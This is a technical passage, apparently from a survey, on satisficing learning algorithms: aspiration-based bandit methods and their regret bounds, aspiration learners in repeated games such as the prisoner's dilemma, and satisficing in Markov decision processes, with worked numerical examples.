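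| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The best arm fails on its first pull, so its average is 0. A learner that always pulled the arm with the highest average would stop pulling it. RS returns to it in step 8 because the other two scores have fallen further.

On average, a pull changes an arm's score by its mean reward minus S. The 0.9 arm gains 0.1 per pull, the 0.7 arm loses 0.1, and the 0.5 arm loses 0.3, so the learner tends to drop the worst arm fastest. The scores of unpulled arms stay the same, but under UCB an unpulled arm's bonus keeps growing, so the learner never stops returning to bad arms.

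Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, prove that if some arm is above S, RS eventually pulls only such arms. They also derive a limit on ordinary regret for the case where S is halfway between the means of the best and second-best arms. If those means are μ* and μ₂, regret never exceeds

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*} (\mu^*-\mu_i)\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{4\sigma_i^2}{(\mu^*-\mu_2)^2}\right),$$

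where σ_i² is the variance of arm i's rewards or of the best arm's, whichever is larger. For the three arms above, the limit is 14.5 however long the learner runs.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their derivation of this limit is not strict. They treat the number of pulls of each arm as fixed, although it depends on the rewards, and they assume that nearly all pulls so far have gone to the best arm, which may be false early in a run. In their simulations, regret still stayed below the limit. After a million steps with two arms that succeeded 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, RS chose the better one in nearly every run.

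Michel and colleagues' rigorous proof for Simple-Sat also establishes constant regret at such a level, independently of this argument. When only the best arm is above S, their bounds on the pulls of unsatisfactory arms also bound ordinary regret. For the three arms with S = 0.8, this bound is about 170, which is much looser but still constant.

The harder problem is choosing S. The learner needs a number between the mean rewards of the best and second-best arms, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi themselves call this a type of "cheating". The range of suitable levels also shrinks as arms are added. If the means are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 0.11 with 8 arms and 0.01 with 100.

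Tamatsukuri and Takahashi compared RS with other algorithms on 100 such arms, averaging over 1,000 runs. RS found the best arm soonest and had the lowest regret. A method much like Simple-Sat did badly even with the same ideal level, because it picked at random whenever no arm's average reached that level. RS also beat a tuned version of UCB, but UCB had no information about the arms' means, so that comparison mainly shows the value of that information.

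### When no arm reaches the level

With S = 1, a success adds nothing to an arm's RS score and a failure subtracts 1, so the learner always pulls the arm with the fewest failures. This keeps failures about equal across arms. The 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 arms fail in 10%, 30% and 50% of their pulls, so the learner pulls them about 65%, 22% and 13% of the time. Compared with always pulling the 0.9 arm, it loses nearly 0.1 units of reward per step, or about 960 over 10,000 steps.

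That is less than half of what the learner with S = 0.6 loses by settling on the 0.7 arm. Aiming too high was the worse mistake in the model of Landgren and colleagues, but it is not always worse, because a dissatisfied RS learner still pulls the best arm most often. Sat-UCB does even better over a long run, because it falls back on UCB and its ordinary regret grows only as log T.

Shinriki and colleagues later tested RS on 8 arms with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, averaging over 1,000 runs. At the ideal level, RS had lower ordinary regret than Sat-UCB+, the simpler variant of Sat-UCB. With S = 1, regret grew linearly for both RS and Softsatisficing, a version of RS that chooses arms at random with probabilities based on how far each arm falls short of S.

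Shinriki and colleagues explain the endless exploration by rewriting the RS score. Adding S to every score doesn't change which arm wins, and it turns the score into an estimate of the arm's reward:

$$q_i = (1-\rho_i)\,S + \rho_i\,\hat\mu_i.$$

This has the same form as a Bayesian estimate, which averages a prior guess with the data. The prior guess for every arm is the aspiration level S. Its weight equals the total number of times the learner has pulled the other arms, so it grows while an arm goes untried. In ordinary Bayesian inference, pulling one arm does not change the strength of the prior for another independent arm, so RS only resembles Bayesian updating.

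Shinriki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two arms that succeed 20% and 80% of the time and S = 0.6. The learner alternates between them for the first 100 steps, which should bring its estimate for the worse arm to about 0.4, and then stops pulling that arm. By step 1,000, the worse arm accounts for only 5% of pulls and its estimate has risen to about 0.58, although the learner still stores all 50 of its results. A standard Bayesian estimate would stay near 0.2. Shinriki and colleagues call this drift "pseudo-forgetting".

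An abandoned arm's estimate rises towards S but never passes it. If the current arm's estimate stays above S, the learner does not switch back. If every arm is below S, an abandoned arm's estimate eventually overtakes the current arm's, so the learner keeps switching.

### Lowering the level from data

Shinriki and colleagues' remedy is to lower an unreachable level as evidence accumulates. In each step, the learner finds the arm g with the highest average so far and computes a candidate level from every other arm j:

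$$S_j = \hat\mu_g + \frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}(\hat\mu_g-\hat\mu_j), \qquad \tau_j = e^{-n_j d(\hat\mu_j,\hat\mu_g)}.$$

Here n_j is the number of pulls of arm j, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly arm j's results would fit a true mean as high as μ̂_g. The learner uses the highest candidate level or the original S, whichever is lower.

Suppose the three arms' observed averages equal their true means and the original level is 1. After 10 pulls of each arm, the new level is about 0.955. After 20 it is 0.910, and after 50 it is barely above 0.9. While there is little data, the level stays high enough for the learner to keep checking the 0.7 arm. As the evidence against that arm grows, the level falls towards the best average and the learner concentrates on the 0.9 arm.

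With this adjustment, RS had lower regret than Sat-UCB+ when the original level was 1. Shinriki and colleagues offer no guarantee for the method, and they tested it only on arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and fixed reward probabilities. The method also can't correct a level that is too low. With S = 0.6, an arm averaging 0.7 meets the level, so nothing prompts the learner to look for the 0.9 arm.

A learner can reduce that danger by starting with a high target success rate and lowering it only if every arm fails. Liu and Halpern designed such a method for a learner with limited memory, which they model as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The learner tests one arm at a time, using a counter to compare the arm's successes with the number expected at the target rate. It rejects the arm if the successes fall far enough below that number and keeps the arm for good if they rise far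 enough above it. After lowering the target, the learner tests the arms again. With targets of 0.95, 0.85 and so on, the 0.9 arm would probably be the first to pass.

Because acceptance is final, the learner should require more evidence to accept an arm than to reject one. A lucky run can still make it keep a bad arm forever. Liu and Halpern prove that a learner with a fixed number of states can't avoid some loss, except in special cases such as when an arm always succeeds. It either risks settling on the wrong arm or never stops trying inferior ones, so its average regret per step doesn't always fall to zero. Adding states can make the loss arbitrarily small. In simulations, the method compared well with Thompson sampling even with relatively few states, although Thompson sampling needs unlimited memory to store its growing counts.

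Simon expected aspirations to rise as well as fall. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) represents this with a moving average. A manager's aspiration is for an improvement in performance, and after each period it becomes

$$a_{t+1} = \alpha\,\Delta P_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t,$$

where ΔP_t is the latest change in performance and α sets how fast the aspiration adapts. With α = 0.5, a manager who hoped for an improvement of 4 and got 10 will next hope for 7. If performance then drops by 9, the aspiration becomes −1, and the manager will accept a small decline. This flexibility can help a searcher leave a position where every small change makes things worse. But an aspiration that follows experience can also come to accept steadily worsening results, so a designer who needs a minimum standard should set it separately.

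### When a satisficer can match a maximizer

With a few arms and a long run, a satisficer has lower ordinary regret than a good maximizer only if it has extra information, such as a level that separates the best arm from the rest. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) shows that knowing the best arm's exact mean is also enough to keep regret constant. The saving can still be small. For the three arms above, it can't be much more than the 19 units that a good maximizer loses over 10,000 steps.

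When there are infinitely many arms, the designer can sometimes work out a good level from the length of the run. Bonald and Proutiere (2013) studied arms with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their learner tests one arm at a time and keeps an arm for good once it meets two targets, one for the number of successes before its first failure and one for the number before its m-th failure. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) gives these targets for a run of n steps as

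$$\left\lfloor\sqrt[3]{n/2}\right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor m\sqrt{n/2}\right\rfloor.$$

With n = 10,000 and m = 2, an arm must succeed 17 times before its first failure and 141 times before its second. With n = 200, the targets are only 4 and 20, because a shorter run leaves less time to benefit from a better arm. For long runs and large m, regret comes arbitrarily close to √(2n), or about 141 for 10,000 steps, which is the lowest any algorithm can achieve on this problem. Satisficing is therefore nearly optimal for maximizing reward here, but setting the targets requires knowing the run length and the distribution of the arms.

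*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compared this method with a greedy algorithm that takes a sample of the arms and pulls the one with the highest average so far. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the two-target method did better when success rates were uniformly distributed, the case it was designed for. The paper found the greedy algorithm more robust, based on a second test in which good arms were rarer. The greedy algorithm also works with rewards other than 0 and 1.

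If the learner doesn't know a suitable level, it could try to find one by alternating between satisficing and adjusting the level, as Ortner proposes in *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*. In the three-arm example, a learner that has settled on the 0.7 arm might raise its level from 0.6 to 0.75, which would lead it to the 0.9 arm. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's argument for finite regret still works if the level changes, as long as the level eventually stays between the best two arms.

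It is hard to tell when to stop raising the level. If the learner raises it again to 0.95, no arm will meet it, but a few bad results don't prove that an arm is below 0.95. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest running several learners at once with different levels. If the learner at 0.85 succeeds and the one at 0.95 fails, the best arm is probably between those levels. But each learner has to explore separately, and a few bad results still don't prove that the one at 0.95 has failed.

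Ortner accepts that this approach can't improve on the theoretical limits for maximizers overall, but expects new insights and hopes for better performance in practice. The experiments with Sat-UCB+ give some support for that hope, since its ordinary regret was nearly constant when S was slightly above the best arm's mean. Ortner also reports a result for two arms in which satisficing regret grows only as the logarithm of 1 over the exceeding gap. Raising the level from 0.1 to 0.01 below the best arm's mean would therefore only about double the bound. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) is funding the project with €187,741 until September 2027.

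## Keeping to a level when rewards change or other learners respond

Satisficing regret can stay constant in a fixed bandit because old rewards remain good evidence. Suppose S is 0.6 and an arm has averaged 0.7 over a thousand pulls. Simple-Sat uses the average of all past rewards, so a few bad results will hardly ever make it drop that arm. But if the arm's true mean then falls to 0.5, its average stays above 0.6 for about another thousand pulls, which adds about 100 to satisficing regret. After ten thousand pulls averaging 0.7, the delay would be ten times as long.

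### Rewards that change at unknown times

Zhang and colleagues divide a run of T rounds into L segments. The arms' mean rewards are constant within a segment, and at least one arm is above S in each, but the learner doesn't know when a new segment starts. If it did, it could restart a constant-regret algorithm at every change, and its regret would depend on L but not on T. In March 2026 they proved that without this knowledge regret must grow with log T, even if there is only one change. In their hard case, one of two arms is Δ above S, the other is Δ below, and the arms swap places at each change. Whatever the learner does, its worst-case regret is at least on the order of

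$$\frac{L}{\Delta}\log\frac{\Delta^2 T}{L} \qquad \text{for } L \ge 2 \text{ and } \Delta^2T \ge 13L.$$

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. A learner playing the good arm can notice the swap only through a run of poor rewards, which can also happen by chance. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the chance that n pulls of a good arm average less than S is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). In a fixed bandit, n keeps growing, so these chances have a finite sum. If the arm may have changed, only recent rewards are evidence about its current mean, so the learner repeatedly runs the same risk of a false alarm.

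The learner has about T opportunities for a false alarm, so it must wait for a run of about 2 log T/Δ² poor rewards to keep the expected number of false alarms near one. When the swap comes, it therefore pulls the bad arm about that many times before reacting, and loses Δ on each pull. For Δ = 0.1, the delay is about 1,800 pulls over 10,000 rounds and 2,800 over a million. Reacting faster would cause more false alarms, each of which makes the learner try the bad arm.

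The formal proof has to cover learners that don't test for changes in this way, so it measures how much information a run gives about when the swap happened. An analyst with the full record of a run could guess which of many time windows contained the swap and be right at least a quarter of the time. The record must therefore contain an amount of information about the timing that grows with the logarithm of the number of windows. But a pull is informative about the timing only if the learner is unsure whether the arm is still good. Zhang and colleagues show that the information from one pull is at most 4Δ² times the probability that the arm is bad, so the learner can't get the information without some bad pulls.

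The constants in this proof are small, so for Δ = 0.1, one swap and a million rounds, the lower bound on regret is only about 2. The theorem rules out a constant upper bound, but it doesn't show that a single change causes large regret in a run of ordinary length.

Their own algorithm, Nonstationary-Sat, matches the growth rate. It works as follows:

1. While it has no preferred arm, it pulls the arms in turn. For each arm, it averages the most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards, and subtracts a margin from each average.
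2. If any of these lower bounds reaches S, that arm becomes the preferred one, and the algorithm discards the arm's past rewards.
3. It plays the preferred arm until one of the recent averages plus its margin is below S. It then discards the rewards again and returns to the first step.

The short windows let the algorithm react to a change without waiting for old rewards to wash out. Apart from a constant factor, each unsatisfactory arm in each segment adds

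$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\frac{\Delta_i}{(\mu^*-S)^2}\right)\log T$$

to the regret bound, where Δ_i is the arm's distance below S and μ* is the best mean in that segment. The same two terms, without the logarithm, appear in the bounds for a fixed bandit.

However, the margin is wide, at √(2(4 log T + log K)/w) for K arms and a window of w rewards. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm would typically keep a preferred arm that had fallen to 0.1 below S until the window reached 8,192 pulls, which is most of the run. In a million rounds it would take 16,384 pulls, so the algorithm is better suited to long runs or large gaps. In such runs, satisficing is still much easier than keeping up with the best arm, for which the usual regret rate is about √(LT).

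Constant regret is possible again if one arm stays above S throughout and no arm falls from above S to below it. Arms can still improve, and a bad arm's mean can move around below S. Zhang and colleagues prove that Simple-Sat then works without modification, with a regret bound that doesn't depend on T or L. An improved arm may look worse than it is, but overlooking it adds no regret while another good arm is available. These conditions might suit a choice between suppliers whose service only gets better, but they exclude the more worrying case of a supplier that becomes unreliable after years of good service.

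### Following a good sequence of actions

A fixed level can also be a poor standard when rewards change for every arm at once. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo simulate an experiment with two arms, such as two versions of a web page, where shocks to users' behaviour raise or lower both rewards together. In one run of 1,000 periods, both rewards swing widely but the better arm changes only five times. A learner with a fixed S might start searching whenever a shock pushed its current arm below S, even though the other arm had fallen just as far.

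Min and Russo instead compare the learner with a satisficing sequence of actions, which the designer chooses to be nearly optimal but easier to follow than the optimal sequence. For example, the sequence might stay with an arm until that arm is more than D below the best one, and then switch to the best. If two arms alternate in being better by 0.05 and D is 0.1, this sequence never switches, while the optimal one switches every time the lead changes. In each period, their version of satisficing Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the sequence uses that arm.

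The learner's average shortfall from the sequence is at most √(Γ·I) per period. As in a fixed bandit, Γ is the price of information in squared regret. I is the information about the changing environment, per period, that someone would need in order to follow the sequence. For the best sequence made up of at most m unbroken stretches on one arm, I is at most

$$\frac{m}{T}\left(1+\log\left(1+\frac{T}{m}\right)+\log K\right).$$

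With two arms, m = 5 and rewards that vary by about 1, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.37 per period over 1,000 periods and 0.05 over 100,000. Over a long run, a learner can therefore follow rare switches with little shortfall per period, however erratic the rewards are between switches.

Thompson sampling can do badly when rewards change. Suppose each arm's mean is the sum of a fixed part and a part that changes completely from one period to the next. Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn the second part, which is out of date before the learner can use it. A satisficing version that looks for the arm with the best fixed part can settle on one arm. But the designer needs a probability model of how the rewards change.

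### Two learners with moving aspirations

Rewards may also change because another player is learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, that is, the only pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing its action alone. Both players would still get more if they both cooperated.

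An aspiration learner can play this game without knowing the payoffs or seeing the other player's actions. It repeats its action if its latest payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise may try another. Its new aspiration is then a weighted average of the old one and the payoff, as in the moving-average model of managers' aspirations. The old aspiration has weight λ and the payoff has weight 1 − λ, so the aspiration changes slowly when λ is close to 1. In the following run, λ = 0.9, both aspirations start at 3.5, and a dissatisfied player picks an action at random.

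| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Aspirations after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 3.25, 3.25 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | 3.33, 2.93 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 3.09, 2.73 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | 2.78, 2.86 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2.60, 2.67 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.64, 2.71 |

After round 2, player 1 is satisfied and defects again, but player 2 is dissatisfied and changes its action, so player 1 loses its advantage. While both aspirations are above 1 and no higher than 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. They reach it by chance in round 6 and then keep cooperating, because their aspirations rise towards 3 but never exceed it.

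This depends on aspirations falling slowly enough for the players to find cooperation first. With λ = 0.5, a payoff of 1 followed by a payoff of 0 lowers an aspiration from 2 to 0.75. If both aspirations are at 1 or below, mutual defection satisfies both players, and they can keep defecting.

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues proved that two such players cooperate most of the time in the long run, provided that their aspirations adjust slowly enough and undergo rare random shifts, called trembles. A dissatisfied player in their model switches actions with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short of the aspiration.

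The trembles can move players out of mutual defection. Suppose both aspirations have settled at 1, and a tremble raises player 1's to 1.2. Player 1 is now dissatisfied and may try cooperating. This gives player 2 a payoff of 4, which lifts player 2's aspiration slightly above 1. When player 1 returns to defecting, both get 1 and both are dissatisfied. If both then switch to cooperating at the same time, they each get 3 and keep cooperating.

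A tremble can also disturb cooperation, but cooperation recovers more easily. If player 1 defects, player 2 gets 0 and soon defects too. Both then get 1 while their aspirations are still near 3, so they keep switching. Mutual cooperation satisfies them again once their aspirations have fallen below 3. If aspirations adjust quickly, they might fall to 1 before the players return to cooperation.

Cooperation is less certain in a wider class of models. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), players keep their aspirations fixed while they play a game many times, then adjust them to the average payoff. A lasting pair of actions must be either Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for both players, or a "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can hurt the other by changing its action. Mutual defection is protected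 because a player who stops defecting only helps the other. Both kinds of outcome can last, and the players' initial aspirations affect which one they reach.

Playing the same partner repeatedly also helps players cooperate. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) models a large population whose members get a new partner every period and share one aspiration, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. Cooperation in this model is only partial.

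### Larger groups

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the game to N agents, each of whom divides M units of a resource between itself and the group. With two agents and the paper's usual setting, each unit an agent keeps is worth 0.6 to it, and each unit it gives is worth 0.5 to each agent. An agent therefore does best by keeping everything, although the group does best when everyone gives everything. They scale the rewards so that the group's average is 1 if everyone gives everything and 0 if nobody gives anything. A dissatisfied agent picks one of its M + 1 options at random.

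They compared this rule with two other kinds of learner. Q-learning agents, in groups of two, three and ten, usually ended up giving nothing. The second kind estimated what the other agents would do and favoured the options with the highest expected reward. In groups of five, their average reward fell from 0.5 when they ignored the estimates and chose at random, to 0.36 when they favoured the better options somewhat, and to 0.012 when they favoured them strongly.

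Pairs of satisficing agents did much better over 500 games. Their average reward fell as the number of options grew, but mostly because they settled on outcomes slightly short of full cooperation. Larger groups had more trouble. With around ten agents and a moderate number of options, the average reward approached 0.5, no better than random choice. All the agents can be satisfied at once only if many independent random choices turn out well together. Stimpson and Goodrich's guarantee that cooperation is likely also requires the agents to start with high and similar aspirations and to lower them slowly.

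### Opponents who exploit a satisficer

A satisficer that keeps cooperating with a defector would be easy to exploit. Stimpson and Goodrich show that their agent usually avoids this when all the others give nothing. Its aspiration falls to just below 0, the reward for also giving nothing. For a while, giving nothing is the only satisfactory option, because giving even one unit yields a negative reward. If the agent tries giving nothing during that time, it keeps doing so.

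The length of this window depends on λ. With M = 10 and λ = 0.99, the agent has a guaranteed probability of about 60% of learning to give nothing, by their formula. With λ = 0.999, the guaranteed probability exceeds 99.99%, but learning takes about ten times as long. The theorem assumes that the others never change their behaviour, and Stimpson and Goodrich acknowledge that a coalition of clever agents could manipulate a satisficer.

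Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how a single opponent can do it. In one of their games, the satisficer's action A pays 4 or −9 and action B pays 3 or 2, depending on the opponent's choice. The satisficer can guarantee itself 2 by always playing B. The opponent can see its aspiration and its next action, and uses a method called pumping:

1. When the satisficer is content with B, the opponent lets B pay 3 until the aspiration rises above 2.
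2. The opponent then makes B pay 2. The satisficer is dissatisfied and starts choosing at random.
3. When the satisficer tries A, the opponent makes A pay −9. The aspiration drops below 2, so the satisficer becomes content with B again.

With λ = 0.9, eight payoffs of 3 raise the aspiration from 1.0 to 2.1, and a payoff of −9 then lowers it to about 1.0. Even if the satisficer plays A only once per cycle, its ten payoffs average 1.7, less than the 2 it could have had for certain. Updating the aspiration more slowly reduces the loss, because the aspiration then follows the long-run average more closely and the opponent has to give the satisficer more to raise it.

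In a second game, the satisficer has a third action, which pays at most 1.8. If pumping lowers its aspiration that far, it may settle on the third action permanently. An opponent can exploit the satisficer without seeing its aspiration. WoLF-PHC, a reinforcement learner that adapts faster when it is losing, learned to do so in this game when λ was 0.99. With λ = 0.999, the satisficer earned more than 2 on average, although Crandall and Goodrich caution that WoLF-PHC might have succeeded with different settings.

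Two satisficers can also fail to cooperate even when neither exploits the other. In another of their games, player 1 gets 3 from its first action whatever player 2 does, but both would do better at an outcome that gives them 4 and 3 respectively. If player 1's aspiration is 2.9 and it happens to try the first action, it never switches. Player 2 can then get at most 2, and eventually lowers its aspiration to match.

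Crandall and Goodrich address both problems with SALT, which occasionally shifts its aspiration and learns to shift it towards levels that have led to high payoffs. They prove that, against any opponent, SALT's long-run average payoff is very likely to be close to what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. Two SALT learners also reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome in most games. The guarantee against any opponent is weak in games that reward unpredictability. In matching pennies, where each player wins or loses 1, any fixed action can lose every time, so the guaranteed level is −1, while a player that chooses at random can expect 0.

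Slow adjustment can be an advantage in bargaining too. Napel (2002) simulated aspiration learners in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players did better if they were slow to adapt their aspirations and slow to change their actions when dissatisfied. A stubborn learner gives the other side time to lower its demands first, but if both are stubborn, they may go a long time without agreeing.

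### Choosing among strategies, and playing with people

Repeating or changing a single action is a crude way to negotiate. Crandall and colleagues later applied the same idea to whole strategies, called experts. One expert might protect the player's guaranteed payoff, while another might offer a particular deal and punish a partner who breaks it. Their algorithm, S++, uses its aspiration to narrow down the experts it chooses from. Unlike the simpler satisficers, it needs a description of the game to construct the experts.

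In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in many repeated two-player games, and S++ had the best overall record. They then let S++ exchange simple messages, such as proposals and threats, and tested this version, called S#, with people. Without messages, people seldom established cooperation with S# or with each other. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair, and people cooperated with S# about as often as with other people. Because the human pairs improved as much, the gain seems to come largely from communication and not from the aspiration rule alone.

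Experiments with people also cast doubt on the assumption that a dissatisfied player picks its next action at random. *No Switchbacks* tested aspiration models on people playing the ultimatum game and found that aspirations influenced their choices. A model in which players explore other options before returning to a strategy they have just rejected predicted behaviour better than the standard model, which allows them to return immediately.

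## Extending satisficing to many-step tasks and neural networks

In a bandit problem, a learner can compare each arm's average reward with S. In a many-step task, that test can rule out actions the agent needs, because an action that earns nothing may lead to a state where rewards are high. Suppose a warehouse robot at its depot can tidy up, which earns 0.3 per step on average, or drive to a shelf, which earns nothing. From the shelf it can only return with a parcel, which earns 0.9 on average, so driving back and forth earns 0.45 per step. With S = 0.4, only driving back and forth is good enough. Judging the robot by each step's shortfall from S, as in a bandit, would reverse this ranking. Each drive to the shelf would fall short by 0.4, or 0.2 per step over the round trip, while tidying would fall short by only 0.1 per step.

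The level therefore has to apply to the average reward of a whole policy, and there can be many policies. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign one action to every state. Testing each policy separately, as if it were an arm, would waste data because the policies overlap. If the robot finds that a corridor is often blocked, it can lower its estimate for every policy that uses the corridor.

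### Constant regret in Markov decision processes

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025), in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the constant-regret results for bandits to MDPs. Their learner works in episodes and follows a single policy π_k for the L_k steps of episode k. Its satisficing regret is

$$\sum_k L_k \max\{S-\rho(\pi_k),\,0\},$$

where ρ(π) is the long-run average reward per step under policy π. A hundred steps of tidying add 10 to the robot's regret, and a hundred steps of driving back and forth add nothing.

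Their first algorithm, SAT-RL, estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of every action. For an MDP with N states, it works as follows:

1. Try every action in every state at least N + 1 times, and keep sampling until the estimated model contains a route from each state to every other.
2. Compute the best policy in the estimated model.
3. If that policy's estimated average reward is at least S, follow it until it has visited every state it keeps returning to. Then go back to step 2.
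4. Otherwise, raise the minimum number of tries by N, sample until every action has reached the new minimum, and go back to step 2.

The robot has two states, so it starts with three tries of each action. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and tidying and returning with a parcel each succeed in two of the three tries. The robot's estimates are 0.67 per step for tidying and 0.33 for driving back and forth, so it tidies. If it then fails three times in a row, its estimate for tidying drops to 0.33. Neither policy now reaches 0.4, so the robot raises the minimum to five tries and makes two more trips to the shelf. If both succeed, its estimate for driving back and forth rises to 0.4, and it adopts that policy.

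As with Simple-Sat, following a bad policy produces the data needed to show that it's bad. The estimate for a policy can be badly wrong only if the learner has rarely tried some action that the policy regularly uses. Each time the learner follows the policy, it tries those actions again, including the rarely tried one. The number of mistaken episodes therefore depends on the number of state-action pairs (40 with 10 states and 4 actions) and how many tries each pair needs, not on the number of policies, which is about a million.

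Hajiabolhassan and Ortner prove that if the best policy's average reward ρ* is above S, expected satisficing regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a term that is usually small, the bound for A actions is

$$\frac{A N^2 d^{7/2}}{(\rho^*-S)^2}+\frac{\Delta_{\max}\,A N^2 d_W^3}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

Here d is the diameter, the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. The larger d_W is the longest such average under any policy that gets there. Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest shortfalls among unsatisfactory policies. The first term accounts for exploring while the best policy looks too poor, and the second accounts for following bad policies that look good enough. By comparison, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025)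 presents an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows in proportion to log T, the slowest growth any reasonable learner can achieve.

The constant can be very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and a best policy 0.1 above S, the first term alone is about 126 million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a learner can lose at most 1 per step, and the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 126 million steps. The smallest achievable loss may be far lower. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner prove that in some MDPs every learner must lose at least on the order of AN/Δ_min, which is only 400 if Δ_min is also 0.1. They suspect that parts of the upper bound are artifacts of their proof.

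The theorem also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, so that it can recover from any mistake. This excludes a robot that can fall down the stairs and break. The agent must also know the full list of states in advance. The bound applies to the policies' long-run average rewards, not to the rewards the agent collects, whose random variation grows as √T.

A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, handles levels that may be unattainable. It replaces the even sampling in step 4 with UCRL2, which applies the optimism of UCB to MDPs. If S is below ρ*, satisficing regret is still constant, but as in a bandit, the learner may settle permanently on a suboptimal policy that meets S, and ordinary regret then grows linearly. If no policy exceeds S, ordinary regret grows no faster with time than UCRL2's.

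These results also apply to a safety constraint, such as a limit on a robot's average energy use. Earlier work achieved a constant total violation of such constraints while maximizing a reward, but only in MDPs where every policy keeps visiting every state. SAT-RL does not require this condition, but it aims only to satisfy the constraint, without also maximizing a reward.

SAT-RL satisfices when it decides whether to explore, but it still computes the best policy in its estimated model. Ortner notes that in a large MDP, finding an adequate policy could be much faster than finding the best one. But an adequate policy clears S by a smaller margin, so its true average is more likely to fall below S if the model is wrong. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related problem, planning when the model's parameters are uncertain. It uses a target return because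 planning for the worst case is often too conservative.

### Learning a model that is good enough for planning

SAT-RL has to sample every action in every state, which is infeasible if the environment contains far more detail than the agent can learn. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) have the agent learn a simplified model instead. The designer accepts some loss relative to the optimum, as in satisficing Thompson sampling, rather than fixing a level S.

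The extension of satisficing to many-step tasks starts from posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the version of Thompson sampling for such tasks. At the start of each episode, PSRL draws a possible MDP from the agent's beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The agent keeps exploring until it has identified the true MDP, including details that hardly affect reward.

Some details don't matter at all. Suppose a left turn takes a driver 5 minutes and leads to one of two junctions, each 11 minutes from work. The whole drive takes 16 minutes either way, so the driver doesn't need to learn which junction is more likely. If the second junction is instead 13 minutes from work and comes up 10% of the time, the true average is 16.2 minutes. A model that gives the two junctions equal chances predicts 17 minutes, which is good enough if an error of 0.8 minutes doesn't matter.

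Two models are value-equivalent if they agree on all predictions of this kind, which add the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. The designer chooses which policies and value functions the models must agree on. Arumugam and Van Roy measure the distortion between two models by the largest squared difference in these predictions. Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling for reinforcement learning (VSRL), does the following in each episode:

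1. Using rate-distortion theory, it finds the simplified model that requires the least information about the true MDP while keeping the expected distortion at or below D.
2. It draws a possible MDP from its beliefs and then a simplified version of that MDP.
3. It follows the best policy for the simplified version until the episode ends.
4. It updates its beliefs about the full MDP.

For K episodes of H steps each, expected regret is at most

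$$\sqrt{\Gamma K\,\mathcal{R}(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified model. It depends on ℛ(D), the information that the model requires, and on Γ, the squared regret per unit of information gained. The second term is the loss from using a simplified model, and it grows with every episode. Suppose there are a thousand episodes of ten steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Prediction errors of 0.01 then give D = 0.0001 and a second term of 200, out of a possible total reward of 10,000. Errors of 0.1 raise that term to 2,000.

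Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate how an agent could learn less with an environment made up of many small MDPs that all respond to the same action. The nth MDP adds at most 1/n to the reward at each step, so an agent might learn the first thousand and ignore the rest. However, 1/n shrinks so slowly that, with a million MDPs, the ignored ones could together add as much as 6.9 per step, compared with at most 7.5 from the first thousand. Ignoring them is safe only if their rewards are well below those limits or hardly depend on what the agent does.

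The regret bound assumes that Γ stays below some limit in every episode, but Arumugam and Van Roy don't prove that it does. The algorithm is also impractical for large problems, because step 1 requires a search over simplified versions of every MDP the agent considers possible, and step 3 requires solving an MDP in each episode.

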